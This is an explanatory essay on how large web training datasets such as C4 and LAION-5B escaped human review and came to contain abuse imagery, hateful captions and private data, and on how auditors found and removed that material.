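# What unreviewed web training data teaches about unreviewed generated training worlds

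## How training data outgrew human review

Training data is the material a machine-learning model learns from, such as captioned photographs, web pages or records of games. For a long time, the people who built a dataset looked through it themselves or paid others to. From about 2019, the makers of the largest datasets collected more from the web than anyone could read, and they used software to clean it. Researchers who later examined these datasets found child sexual abuse material (CSAM), hate speech, private records and deliberately planted text. Such material is called contamination, meaning that the makers of a dataset did not intend to include it and would have removed it had they seen it.

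Training data may now be outgrowing human review in another part of AI. Developers have begun to train AI systems inside simulated worlds that a second AI model generates as it runs, and no human sees most of what happens in them. Web data is the nearest precedent, but its usefulness as a guide depends partly on why people stopped reviewing it.

### Pretraining and the web crawl

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a large body of text or images, called the pretraining corpus, before anyone adapts it to a particular job. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes what a language model can learn in this stage, from how words are spelled to the fact that a tuba is too large for most backpacks. Nobody has to label the text, because the model practises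 filling in words that the training software has hidden, and the original text supplies the answers. More text usually produces a better model, so developers looked for large sources of it.

The data came from web crawls, which are copies of many web pages that a program collects automatically. The best-known crawl comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) put a recent snapshot at about 300 tebibytes, for some 3 billion pages.

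Raffel and colleagues found that most of the text extracted from a web crawl was menus, error messages and duplicates rather than natural language. They made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, by running the text from April 2019 through a short list of rules, and the procedure included no step in which a person read a page. The software kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. It dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with any word from a public list of obscenities, and pages with a curly bracket, which usually means computer code. It also dropped pages unless a language detector was at least 99% sure they were in English. About 750 gigabytes of text remained.

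### From ImageNet to LAION

Image datasets ended up in the same place, but they started much closer to full human inspection. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li began after arriving at Princeton in 2007, was an attempt to illustrate the nouns of WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. The team took candidate pictures from search engines and needed people to throw out the wrong ones. Li and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, a set of slides on the project's history, show the sum that the team first faced. It assumed 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three people to check every image, and a speed of two images per second:

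40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years.

After a plan to use students failed, the team turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how workers saw a definition and a set of candidate images, and marked those that contained the object. Because people make mistakes and disagree, several voted on each image. At least ten people first voted on a small subset of images in each category to determine how much agreement that category needed. A handful of votes might be enough for "cat", but "Burmese cat" needed more. The resulting dataset had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. An independent group checked 80 of the categories and found that an average of 99.7% of the images were correct.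 *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) quotes Li calling the dataset the "largest hand-curated data set in AI's history".

The ImageNet team had also considered letting machines do part of the sorting. They objected that machine-generated datasets, as Li and Deng put it, "can only match the best algorithms of the time".

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) dates the change to 2021, when several large projects gave up hand curation and crawled the web for images and whatever captions came with them. The makers of one such dataset, ALIGN, argued that costly curation kept datasets small and so held models back. Birhane and colleagues sum up the attitude as "scale beats noise". Another of these projects was CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. OpenAI released the model but not the pairs.

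LAION, a volunteer group, set out to build an open equivalent and used CLIP to filter the data. CLIP converts an image and its caption into two lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. A higher score suggests that the caption fits the image. For *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) took images from Common Crawl along with their alt-text, the description a web page provides in case an image fails to load. They dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, which left 413 million. The following year, the same method cut more than 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion for LAION-5B. People chose the cut-off score after looking at some test results, and the software applied it to everything else.

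Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged in the LAION-5B paper that human control would be "otherwise intractable" at this scale, and that by curating with CLIP they also took on its flaws and biases. Even so, a small CLIP-style model that they trained on LAION-400M classified 62.9% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, against 63.3% for OpenAI's model of the same size. Training on the 2.3 billion English image-text pairs of LAION-5B raised the figure to 65.7%. Results like these gave developers little reason to go back to checking by hand. The 2026 textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* still names the LAION family as the most common base for open work of this kind.

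### What counts as review

Review means that a person inspects individual items before a model trains on them. People reviewed ImageNet's pictures this way, but only a tiny fraction of C4's pages and LAION's images.

The definition of review doesn't specify how carefully the person must look, or what they must look for. ImageNet's workers were asked only whether a given object was in the picture. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) later examined the 1.2 million ImageNet images that most researchers use and found pornographic pictures, photographs taken up women's skirts, and voyeuristic beach shots in categories such as "bikini". A worker asked whether a picture showed a bikini could truthfully answer yes and move on. Review therefore gives someone a chance to object to contamination, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, or that the task will give them a way to.

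Four other practices are easy to mistake for review.

Automated filtering applies a rule or a classifier to every item. A classifier is a model that scores items for some property so that software can remove those above a threshold. People write the rules but do not see what the rules let through. For example, C4's curly-bracket rule removes pages of computer code but does not detect libel.

Having a person check a small sample is a good way to estimate how common something is. Russakovsky and colleagues hand-checked 1,500 of their competition's test images, found 5 errors, and could reasonably infer an error rate of about 0.3%. Sampling works much less well for finding rare and serious material. If one image in a million were illegal, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including at least one, while a corpus the size of LAION-5B would hold nearly 6,000.

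Documentation describes a dataset as a whole: its sources, its size and how it was made. It can be accurate even if nobody has looked at the individual items, and it is often written late. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) wrote some of the first documentation of C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, after other researchers had made and released the dataset.

The last approach is to publish the data so that others can inspect it. Schuhmann and colleagues presented LAION-5B as the wider community's first chance to audit a dataset of that size, and asked users to report whatever the filters had missed. Outsiders who inspected it later found child sexual abuse material, but the dataset was already in circulation by then. The LAION-5B paper lists Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, among the models trained on parts of it.

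LAION-5B is also the hard case for the definition, because its makers did in a sense check every item with a classifier. Beaumont (2022), in *LAION-5B*, the announcement on the group's website, reports that the classifier gave each of the 5.85 billion images a probability of being unsafe, which here mostly meant sexual. It was right 96% of the time on 3,000 images that people had labelled by hand. There is a case for counting this as human review, because the classifier learned from examples that people had labelled, so human judgement indirectly influenced every image's score.

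It still falls outside the definition, because each image was checked against only one question, which somebody had settled in advance. A photograph of a stranger's medical record would get a low score for sexual content and pass, whereas a person shown the same picture might wonder what it was doing there. People are not necessarily more accurate. One tired worker might well do worse than 96%, which is why ImageNet collected several votes. Errors are also harder to find afterwards. A 4% error rate on the test set comes to about 120 pictures, which anyone can look at. The same rate over the whole corpus would come to roughly 230 million, and nobody would know which ones. The true figure could be quite different, since the test set held a balanced mix of safe and unsafe images and the web does not. Beaumont's announcement itself calls the dataset "uncurated" and warns that harmful images may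 remain even in its safe mode.

### The time it would take

A person looking at one image per second would need about 185 years without a pause to view the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B. At 2,000 working hours a year, it would take about 810 years.

| Collection | Images | Viewing without pause | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 14.2 million | 164 days | 2 |
| LAION-400M | 413 million | 13 years | 57 |
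| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | 185 years | 810 |
| LAION-5B candidates before filtering | 50 billion | 1,580 years | 6,900 |

Human review at this scale is possible, but expensive. At one second per image, a single pass over LAION-5B would take about 33 hours each for 49,000 people, the number who worked on ImageNet. At an assumed wage of 15 dollars an hour, that would cost about 24 million dollars, which a large technology company could have paid but a volunteer group could not. This estimate is low, because a second is enough to spot a cat but often too little to tell whether the person in a picture is a child or whether a document is private. Collecting three votes per image would also triple the cost.

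The greater speed of machines probably did more to rule out human review. According to Beaumont, 32 graphics processors analysed all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B in a week. The dataset was also 14 times the size of LAION-400M and followed it by about half a year, so a team of reviewers that had just kept pace with LAION-400M would have needed 14 times as many people for LAION-5B.

Text takes even longer to review. Assuming about six bytes per English word and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, one person reading around the clock would need about 950 years to finish C4, which came from a single month's web crawl.

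### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

An older dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, gave an early sign of trouble. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University by feeding WordNet's nouns to image search engines. They labeled each image with the noun that had returned it and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues noted that nobody had manually verified the collection and that it contained many errors. They raised this as a problem for measuring accuracy, and researchers went on using the data.

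In June 2020 Prabhu and Birhane found that the dataset's labels included racial and misogynistic slurs. Nearly 2,000 images were labeled with one racist slur, VentureBeat reported, and other pictures of people had labels such as "child molester". After The Register contacted MIT, the dataset's creators took it down permanently and asked researchers to delete their copies.

"It is clear that we should have manually screened them," Torralba told The Register, as Futurism also reported. But the formal statement, printed by The Next Web (2020), said that manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image, because the set was too large and its pictures were too small for people to recognise reliably.

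That defence is reasonable for the pictures, although size was the lesser obstacle. Viewing 79 million images at one per second would take 11 working years, well within reach of a crowd like ImageNet's. The defence does not hold for the labels. There were about 76,000 of them, and a person reading one per second would have finished in 21 hours. The slurs stayed in place for more than a decade because nobody read the list. Some problems attributed to scale in later datasets may be similar, so it is worth asking each time which part of the data people really could not have inspected.

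### Experience as training data

The newer kind of training data is produced while an agent practises, so there is no finished file to review beforehand. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in an environment and receives observations in return. As it practises, it also receives a reward, which is a score for how well it did. The training software uses the reward to adjust the agent's policy, the learned rule by which it chooses actions, so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and rewards, is a trajectory. The environment used to be a game or simulator whose rules a programmer had written. It can now be a world model, a learned model that predicts what happens next given the present state and an action. Google DeepMind's agents, for example, have practised inside the predictions of its world model Genie 3. An environment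 that a model produces for agents to practise in is a generated training world.

When agents learn from generated experience, trajectories take the place that web pages and images had in pretraining, and a training run can produce them faster than anyone could watch. The lack of human review in both cases doesn't settle whether the history of web data tells us what to expect from generated experience. People had posted the contaminated material in web corpora before any crawler arrived, and it stayed online for later researchers to find. A trajectory doesn't exist until the agent acts, and its content depends partly on the agent's choices. Unless somebody stores it, it may be gone once the policy has changed.

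## Abuse imagery and private data in web image datasets

LAION's volunteers expected a web crawl to bring in illegal images, and they wrote filters to remove them before release. LAION published both the filters and the data, so outsiders could compare what it had tried to remove with what remained. This makes its datasets a good test of how well software can replace human review.

### LAION's filters

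The filtering steps listed in *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) relied on CLIP, which LAION was already using to match images with captions. The software compared each image with a list of category words, some sexual and others ordinary, such as "selfie" and "landscape". An image was tagged "NSFW" ("not safe for work") if the two closest words were both sexual, "UNSURE" if only one was, and "UNLIKELY" if neither was.

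The software then dropped any image tagged "NSFW" or "UNSURE" whose caption contained a word related to children or teenagers. It also compared the pictures themselves with a set of categories, and dropped an image if either of its two closest matches was related to children. Adult pornography stayed in the dataset with its tag, and users could decide whether to remove it.

Schuhmann described the procedure as very conservative because it threw out many harmless images, but that is little evidence of how many harmful ones got through. LAION's own hand check is more informative. People labelled 3,456 samples and found 12 explicit images, of which the software had tagged 4. Its recall, the share of unwanted items a filter catches, was therefore one third. Twelve images are too few for a precise estimate, but 8 misses in 3,456 would correspond to nearly a million untagged explicit images in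 the full dataset of 413 million. Schuhmann noted that explicit images made up less than 1% of the sample and concluded that this was "not an issue".

Running the steps in sequence was a problem for illegal images. An image that the software had tagged "UNLIKELY" never reached the caption check, even if its caption would have shown that it was illegal.

LAION also seems to have chosen its keywords without expert help. Hendrix (2023) interviewed David Thiel for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Thiel, who later investigated the dataset as chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online harm, thought some of the keywords made sense but "underaged" was a poor choice. It is a legal concept that an image model has little reason to learn, and people who post abuse material avoid the word.

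### The first warnings

Within weeks of LAION-400M's announcement in August 2021, Birhane and colleagues tried LAION's search page for the dataset. Everyday words for women, such as "aunty", returned pornography. CLIP ranked the search results, which might have partly explained this, so they downloaded the captions and counted how many entries had sexual terms. Of the 34,516 captions containing "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, 34% had a sexual term in the caption or the web address. The figure was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun". LAION's software had tagged 79% of the "Desi" entries with sexual terms as "UNLIKELY" to be unsafe for work.

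This test was rough because the list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", which appear in many innocent captions, and because a harmless photograph can have a vulgar caption. So the count isn't an error rate for LAION's tags. But LAION's own sample had already suggested that the tags missed most explicit images, and the two results together were a good reason to fix the filter before building LAION-5B.

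After using LAION-400M to help train an image generator called Imagen, Google's developers also judged the dataset unfit for public use, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Their audit found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google told the outlet that it never released the version of Imagen trained on that data.

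These audits were not designed to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but there were hints that LAION's data might contain it. In 2021 a LAION engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in the group's public chat that they had tried to remove such images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry in LAION-5B to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. Seven months later, a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead and they had removed it anyway. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, later wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and found none.

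Most people could not lawfully have searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse images, even if they could have paid for human review. In the United States it is a federal crime to search for or view such images, even for research, and anyone who comes across them by accident may also be at legal risk.

### How Thiel searched LAION-5B

Thiel began work in September 2023 after a tip from another AI researcher, Alex Champandard, who had noticed a worrying caption. Thiel's team sent an initial sample of suspicious entries to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images, and got no matches. By default, the service accepted about five queries a second, so checking all 5.85 billion images would have taken 37 years, and the team needed a better way to choose which ones to check.

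Thiel (2023), *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several kinds of detection, starting with the LAION-5B images that LAION's own safety classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) put the number of entries examined at more than 32 million, about half a percent of the dataset.

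Thiel's team then sent PhotoDNA only the web addresses of candidate images, and the service fetched the images itself. PhotoDNA uses hash matching, which compares a file's computed fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known files. Its fingerprints are perceptual, so a resized copy of a picture still matches. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view abuse content themselves. They passed matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may lawfully view such images, which confirmed the matches or rejected them as mistakes.

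CLIP gives similar lists of numbers to images with similar subjects, so a nearest-neighbour search could start from each confirmed match and find the entries whose numbers were closest. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the counts for one segment of the dataset. Starting from 27 matches, the search returned 2,773 neighbours, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of those, or about one in 22. The 88 matches represented 43 different images, some of which appeared as many as eight times.

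PhotoDNA recognises only images already on its list. To find others, Thiel used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, which estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM. The highest-scoring images also went to the Canadian centre.

Finally, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supplied a list of cryptographic hashes. These are exact fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters the file at all, so they miss edited copies. But LAION's metadata already contained an exact fingerprint for each image, so Thiel could find a known file even if it was no longer online, as was the case for about 30% of the links the team checked.

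Thiel's study found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The suspected instances make up about one image in 1.8 million, so a hand check as small as LAION's would almost certainly have missed them all.

Thiel called the count a "significant undercount". The lists of known images were incomplete, many links were dead, the team had no access to the images as LAION first downloaded them, and the classifiers that picked out unsafe content made mistakes. An abuse image that LAION's classifier had scored as safe was much less likely to get checked. In the Hendrix interview, Thiel said that dead links alone could make the true total 30 to 50% higher, and guessed from a "gut feeling" that it was two to five times what the team had found. It isn't clear which count Thiel meant. The total would be about 2,000 to 5,000 if the guess was based on the validated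 images, or about 6,500 to 16,000 if it was based on the suspected ones.

LAION (2023) announced on 19 December, the day before Stanford published, that it was withdrawing its datasets. The group later complained that it had learned of the findings only a day in advance, from a journalist, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. The complaint was fair, because security researchers normally warn the people responsible first so that they can act. LAION-5B stayed available longer than necessary, although the earlier seven-month wait for a reply suggests that a private warning might not have led to quick action either.

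Thiel's team scanned no other dataset for the study (Fortune, 2023), so similar collections may have contained similar images. Amazon has since reported finding CSAM in its own training data.

### The repair of LAION-5B

LAION could not simply delete the links to the illegal images, because many people had copies of the old dataset and could have compared them with a corrected version to see exactly which links were gone. Thiel told Hendrix that this problem had changed his mind about whether cleaning was enough. LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so that the illegal ones could not be picked out.

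The group published the result, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had obtained 16.2 million hashes of known or suspected abuse images and links from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and a much shorter list from Thiel (LAION, 2024). LAION had hashed its own images in early 2023 to stop attackers from swapping the pictures behind the links, so it could compare hashes without opening any links.

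| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| Total, counting repeats | | 2,861 |
| Links removed | | 2,236 |

LAION's announcement gives 2,236 as the total of the three match counts, but they add up to 2,861. The difference of 625 is probably because some links, a little over 600, matched more than one list. Some overlap is to be expected, because the Canadian centre had helped validate Stanford's findings.

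LAION then made its larger cuts using its classifier's scores. For the "research" version, it removed the roughly 65 million images that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious words in their captions, or about 29,000 entries for every link that matched a hash list. For the "research-safe" version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 to remove most pornography as well, which brought the total removed to about 176 million.

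The 0.95 threshold is less reliable than LAION's explanation suggests. LAION wrote that it chose 0.95 because the lowest-scoring match was at 0.95 and most were above 0.99. However, its log of the work records 92 samples from Thiel that scored below 0.95. LAION had the hashes for those samples and could remove them individually, but a similar image that was on nobody's list would have stayed in the research version.

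In the announcement, LAION also calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to potential CSAM known to the two charities, and says the result refutes claims of many thousands. This is partly right, because a match does not prove that an image is illegal, and many of the matched links were probably dead by 2024. LAION subtracted Thiel's 1,008 live and validated links from the total to estimate that about 1,228 were dead. The number of matched links that still led to abuse images in 2024 was almost certainly below 2,236.

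But this limit applies only to material that somebody had already listed, not to images that no organisation had come across. Even for listed material, the matching was exact, so it could have missed a resized copy of a known picture. Judging by LAION's own figures, this gap could be large. The two charities' 16.2 million hashes matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 removed links, so at least 1,089 came only from Stanford's list of 3,114. Some of those may have been false positives, but the charities' lists alone would have missed nearly half of what LAION removed, and there is no reason to think that Thiel's search, which concentrated on a small part of the dataset, found everything else.

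LAION also understates how much dead links matter for models. A developer who downloaded the images in 2022 would have trained on pictures that had disappeared by the time anyone checked. Thiel's view that the count was too low is therefore better supported, as a measure of what models were trained on, than LAION's view that it was a maximum.

Re-LAION-5B was nevertheless an improvement, and Thiel praised it. LAION concluded that filters alone could not reliably keep CSAM out of web data, and it recommended that other developers get hash lists from child-protection organisations before releasing a dataset. Thiel had said in 2023 that LAION could have done this from the start.

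### Hateful captions

Filters that look only at pictures can leave harmful captions in place. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared the captions in LAION-400M with those in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, to see whether the larger dataset was also more hateful. They took 100,000 captions from each of the files that make up the two datasets, giving 3.2 million from the smaller and 12.8 million from the larger. A language classifier called pysentimiento then scored each caption from 0 to 1 for being hateful, for targeting a particular person or group, and for being aggressive. A caption counted if any of the three scores was above 0.5:

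Hate Content Rate = 100 × captions counted ÷ captions sampled.

The rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 15%. The audit's main figure is a more cautious 12%, which comes from comparing the low end of LAION-2B-en's margin of error with the high end of LAION-400M's. The rates imply about 1.2 million such captions in LAION-400M and about 8 million in LAION-2B-en.

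The classifier is crude. It gave a political complaint about spending on illegal immigrants a hatefulness score of 0.9, which many readers would dispute. This matters less for the comparison, since the same classifier scored both datasets. A bigger problem is that LAION lowered its minimum CLIP score for image-caption pairs from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two datasets, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible cause of the difference. The audit is good evidence that the larger dataset was worse, but it can't show that size was the cause.

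In the sample from LAION-2B-en, about 6% of the images that LAION's classifier scored as unsafe had captions that scored as hateful, compared with 0.24% of the other images. Removing the images scored as unsafe would lower the rate but leave roughly 5 million hateful captions in the dataset, some of them attached to inoffensive photographs. A person looking at the picture and caption together would have noticed these captions, but an image classifier could not detect them.

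*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the audit, also tested models of the same design that other developers had trained on the two datasets. Each model had to match portrait photographs to one of eight labels, "human being" and seven offensive alternatives. The models trained on the larger dataset were half as likely to choose "human being" as those trained on the smaller one. They were five times as likely to match the faces of Black men with "criminal", and twice as likely to do so for Black women. The datasets differ in their images as well as their captions, so the test can't show that the hateful text caused this change. But it suggests that training on more of the web can make a model's stereotypes worse even as its accuracy improves.

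### Private documents and faces

CSAM is illegal wherever it appears, and organisations keep lists of known material. Private information is harder to define because an image may be harmless on one website and harmful in a training set. In 2022 an artist found that LAION-5B included photographs from the artist's 2013 medical procedure without consent. When a person whose medical records were in the dataset asked for their removal, someone from LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible because LAION distributed only links.

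LAION cooperated more during the 2024 repair. Human Rights Watch sent it 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children but were not abuse images. LAION could confirm only some of them, and removed every link that matched. No hash list would have contained these pictures, so somebody at Human Rights Watch had to look at them and recognise the problem.

The most detailed audit of private data covers DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from Common Crawl. Researchers released it in April 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B, and the two datasets overlap heavily. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) found credit card and passport numbers in CommonPool and estimated that at least 136,000 of its images were résumés.

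CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by running a face detector over the images and having the download software blur every face the detector found. In their own tests, the detector's recall was 90.5%, against 93.8% for a commercial product from Amazon. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring missed real human faces in at least 100 million images. Anyone who downloads the dataset can also turn the blurring off, and because the dataset lists the position of each detected face, it could help someone collect faces.

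People can use a search tool on Hugging Face to ask for the removal of pictures of themselves, but they must suspect that they are in a dataset they have probably never heard of, then go through the results. Deleting a picture from the central list also doesn't remove it from copies people have already downloaded, and by the time of the audit users had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool, about 2.2 million times.

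A common defence of web datasets is that the information was already public. The legal force of this defence depends on the jurisdiction. According to Hong and colleagues, European data protection law covers personal information even when it is openly available, while California's law exempts much of what people or the media have made public. But posting a résumé online for employers is different from agreeing to its use in training an image generator. Hong and colleagues argue that the law should take more account of such differences, since a scraper can gather information that was previously scattered and hard to find.

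### NudeNet

Large size does not explain every failure of this kind. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build software for detecting nudity. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that it contained nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. NudeNet's images came partly from pornography websites, so a higher rate than in LAION-5B is unsurprising, but about one image in 1,000 was reported, compared with one in 1.8 million in LAION-5B.

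That figure leaves out any abuse images the charity had never seen before, because it did not search for them. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and the website hosting it removed the images only after the charity sent a notice.

At one image per second, one person could have looked through NudeNet in about five working weeks. Anyone who suspected that it contained abuse imagery would still have faced a legal obstacle to looking, but matching the images against hashes of known abuse imagery would have been quick and cheap. As with the label list in 80 Million Tiny Images, the contamination lasted because nobody did a check that they could easily have done.

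NudeNet also weakens the idea that better filters will solve the problem, because the dataset was itself used to train filters. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or relied on a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the trained classifier. People in the second group may never have had the images on their computers, but their work still depended on them.

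### Models trained before the repair

Removing a link from a dataset changes what future models learn from it but doesn't change models already trained on it. Training software downloads the linked images and uses them to make many small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. The finished model is a file of those numbers, with no separate entry for each picture that a developer could find and delete.

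However, Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers got Stable Diffusion and Imagen to produce near copies of some of their training images. This is more likely when an image appears many times in the training data, which is one reason the repeated copies that Thiel found were worrying. Even after a cleaned version of the dataset is released, models trained on the old version may still reproduce a person's picture.

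Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B. Version 2.0 was trained on data filtered to exclude unsafe images, but many users disliked it and stayed with 1.5. Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on 1.5, since people can continue training a released model on their own material. Thiel's report recommended that websites stop distributing models based on 1.5 that lack safety measures.

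LAION withdrew its dataset as soon as the report came out, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway took it down on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released the repaired dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that researcher David Evan Harris had recently asked the company why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of models and code that it no longer actively maintained. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

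It is also uncertain how much a clean dataset would have changed this model. Thiel's report says that the abuse images probably had some influence, but that the model might have been able to produce illegal images without them by combining things it had learned from lawful ones. If so, deleting the 2,236 links and retraining would remove a grave wrong to the children pictured, but it would not make the model safe. Developers would also have to decide which lawful images to leave out, and filtering out whole concepts has limits too.

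By the end of 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission had required companies to delete both their models and improperly obtained data in five cases, according to 404 Media. Deletion can work when a company keeps its model on its own servers, but it is much less useful for a model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is on computers that neither the developer nor a regulator can reach. A year after Runway removed the model, Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reported that people were still making many illegal images with open models that had real abuse images in their training data.

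## Toxic, mislabelled and planted text in web crawls

Language models also learned from web crawls, and researchers usually examined the text only after developers had trained on it. They found three kinds of contamination. Much of it is common web content, such as insults, pornography and phone numbers, which a crawler copies along with everything else. Some comes from mistakes made by the programs that turn a crawl into a corpus. The rest is planted text, which somebody put online for crawlers or AI models to pick up.

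A check that works for one kind of bad text may be useless for another. A list of obscenities can catch some pornography, but it can't show that a page labelled as Hawaiian is really in Twi, a language of Ghana.

### Toxic pages

OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 language model, on about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored this text with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful. They counted documents scoring at least 0.5 as toxic, which came to 4.3% of the total, or roughly 340,000. An open replica of the corpus had a lower share, 2.1%, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities from its own version.

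The replica included web addresses, so Gehman and colleagues could trace where documents had circulated. At least 212,000 documents, or 3%, had appeared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted. By matching the replica against the original, they found that GPT-2 had trained on at least 63,000 such documents.

They then had five language models continue each of 100,000 sentence openings from the replica 25 times. Even for harmless openings, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 48% of the time. Because this figure counts any toxic result in 25 attempts, it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would have seen such text. A follow-up experiment is better evidence that the training data mattered. GPT-2's figure fell to 23% after further training on non-toxic documents and rose to 77% when the further training used toxic ones instead.

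Common Crawl is much larger than GPT-2's corpus, and for *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) had the resources to process only 1% of the files in a snapshot from late 2020, which gave them 5.8 million pages. They looked for hate speech in three ways. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24% of pages, an older statistical classifier flagged 4.02%, and 6.38% contained at least three terms from a list of hateful phrases.

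The three results agree less than they seem to, because the methods flagged different pages. The word-list figure also depends heavily on the threshold, since 17.78% of pages had at least one listed term and 1.16% had ten or more. A few percent is a fair estimate of the scale of the problem, but the results don't support a more precise figure.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a more recent audit, tried to separate pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it, such as a medical article on preventing suicide. The team used GPT-4o to classify a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer corpus of filtered Common Crawl text. They compared the model's answers with human labels on 491 pages. GPT-4o's recall for toxic pages was 79% overall, but 61% for hate and violence and 57% for ideological harm, which includes health disinformation.

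*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) had a broader scope and used simpler tools. Its software could count and search through ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes, and toxicity was one of its sixteen analyses.

| Audit | Text examined | Method | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | GPT-2's web text | Perspective API | 4.3% toxic |
| Gehman and colleagues | Open replica of that text | Perspective API | 2.1% toxic |
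| Luccioni and Viviano | Common Crawl, 5.8 million pages | Two classifiers and a word list | 4.0 to 6.4% hateful |
| Luccioni and Viviano | The same pages | Word list, one or more terms | 2.4% sexual |
| Elazar and colleagues | Ten corpora | Classifier | 1 to 16.5% toxic |
| Mendu and colleagues | Common Crawl, 1 million pages | GPT-4o | 4.1% toxic |
| Mendu and colleagues | C4, 1 million pages | GPT-4o | 2.1% toxic |
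| Mendu and colleagues | FineWeb, 1 million pages | GPT-4o | 3.9% toxic |

Differences between the audits may reflect their methods as much as the text, so the table can't show whether the web became more or less toxic. The last three rows can be compared with each other. C4's toxic share may be lower partly because of its blocklist of obscene words. FineWeb was also filtered, but its toxic share is close to the raw crawl's.

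### Personal details and passwords

Elazar and colleagues also searched for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They estimated that C4 had 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. For mC4-en, the English part of C4's much larger multilingual successor, the estimates were 201 million and 4 billion. They also checked 100 random matches of each type by hand. In C4, 92% of the supposed phone numbers were real, but in the image captions of LAION-2B-en only 7% were, so an unchecked count of phone numbers there would have been badly misleading.

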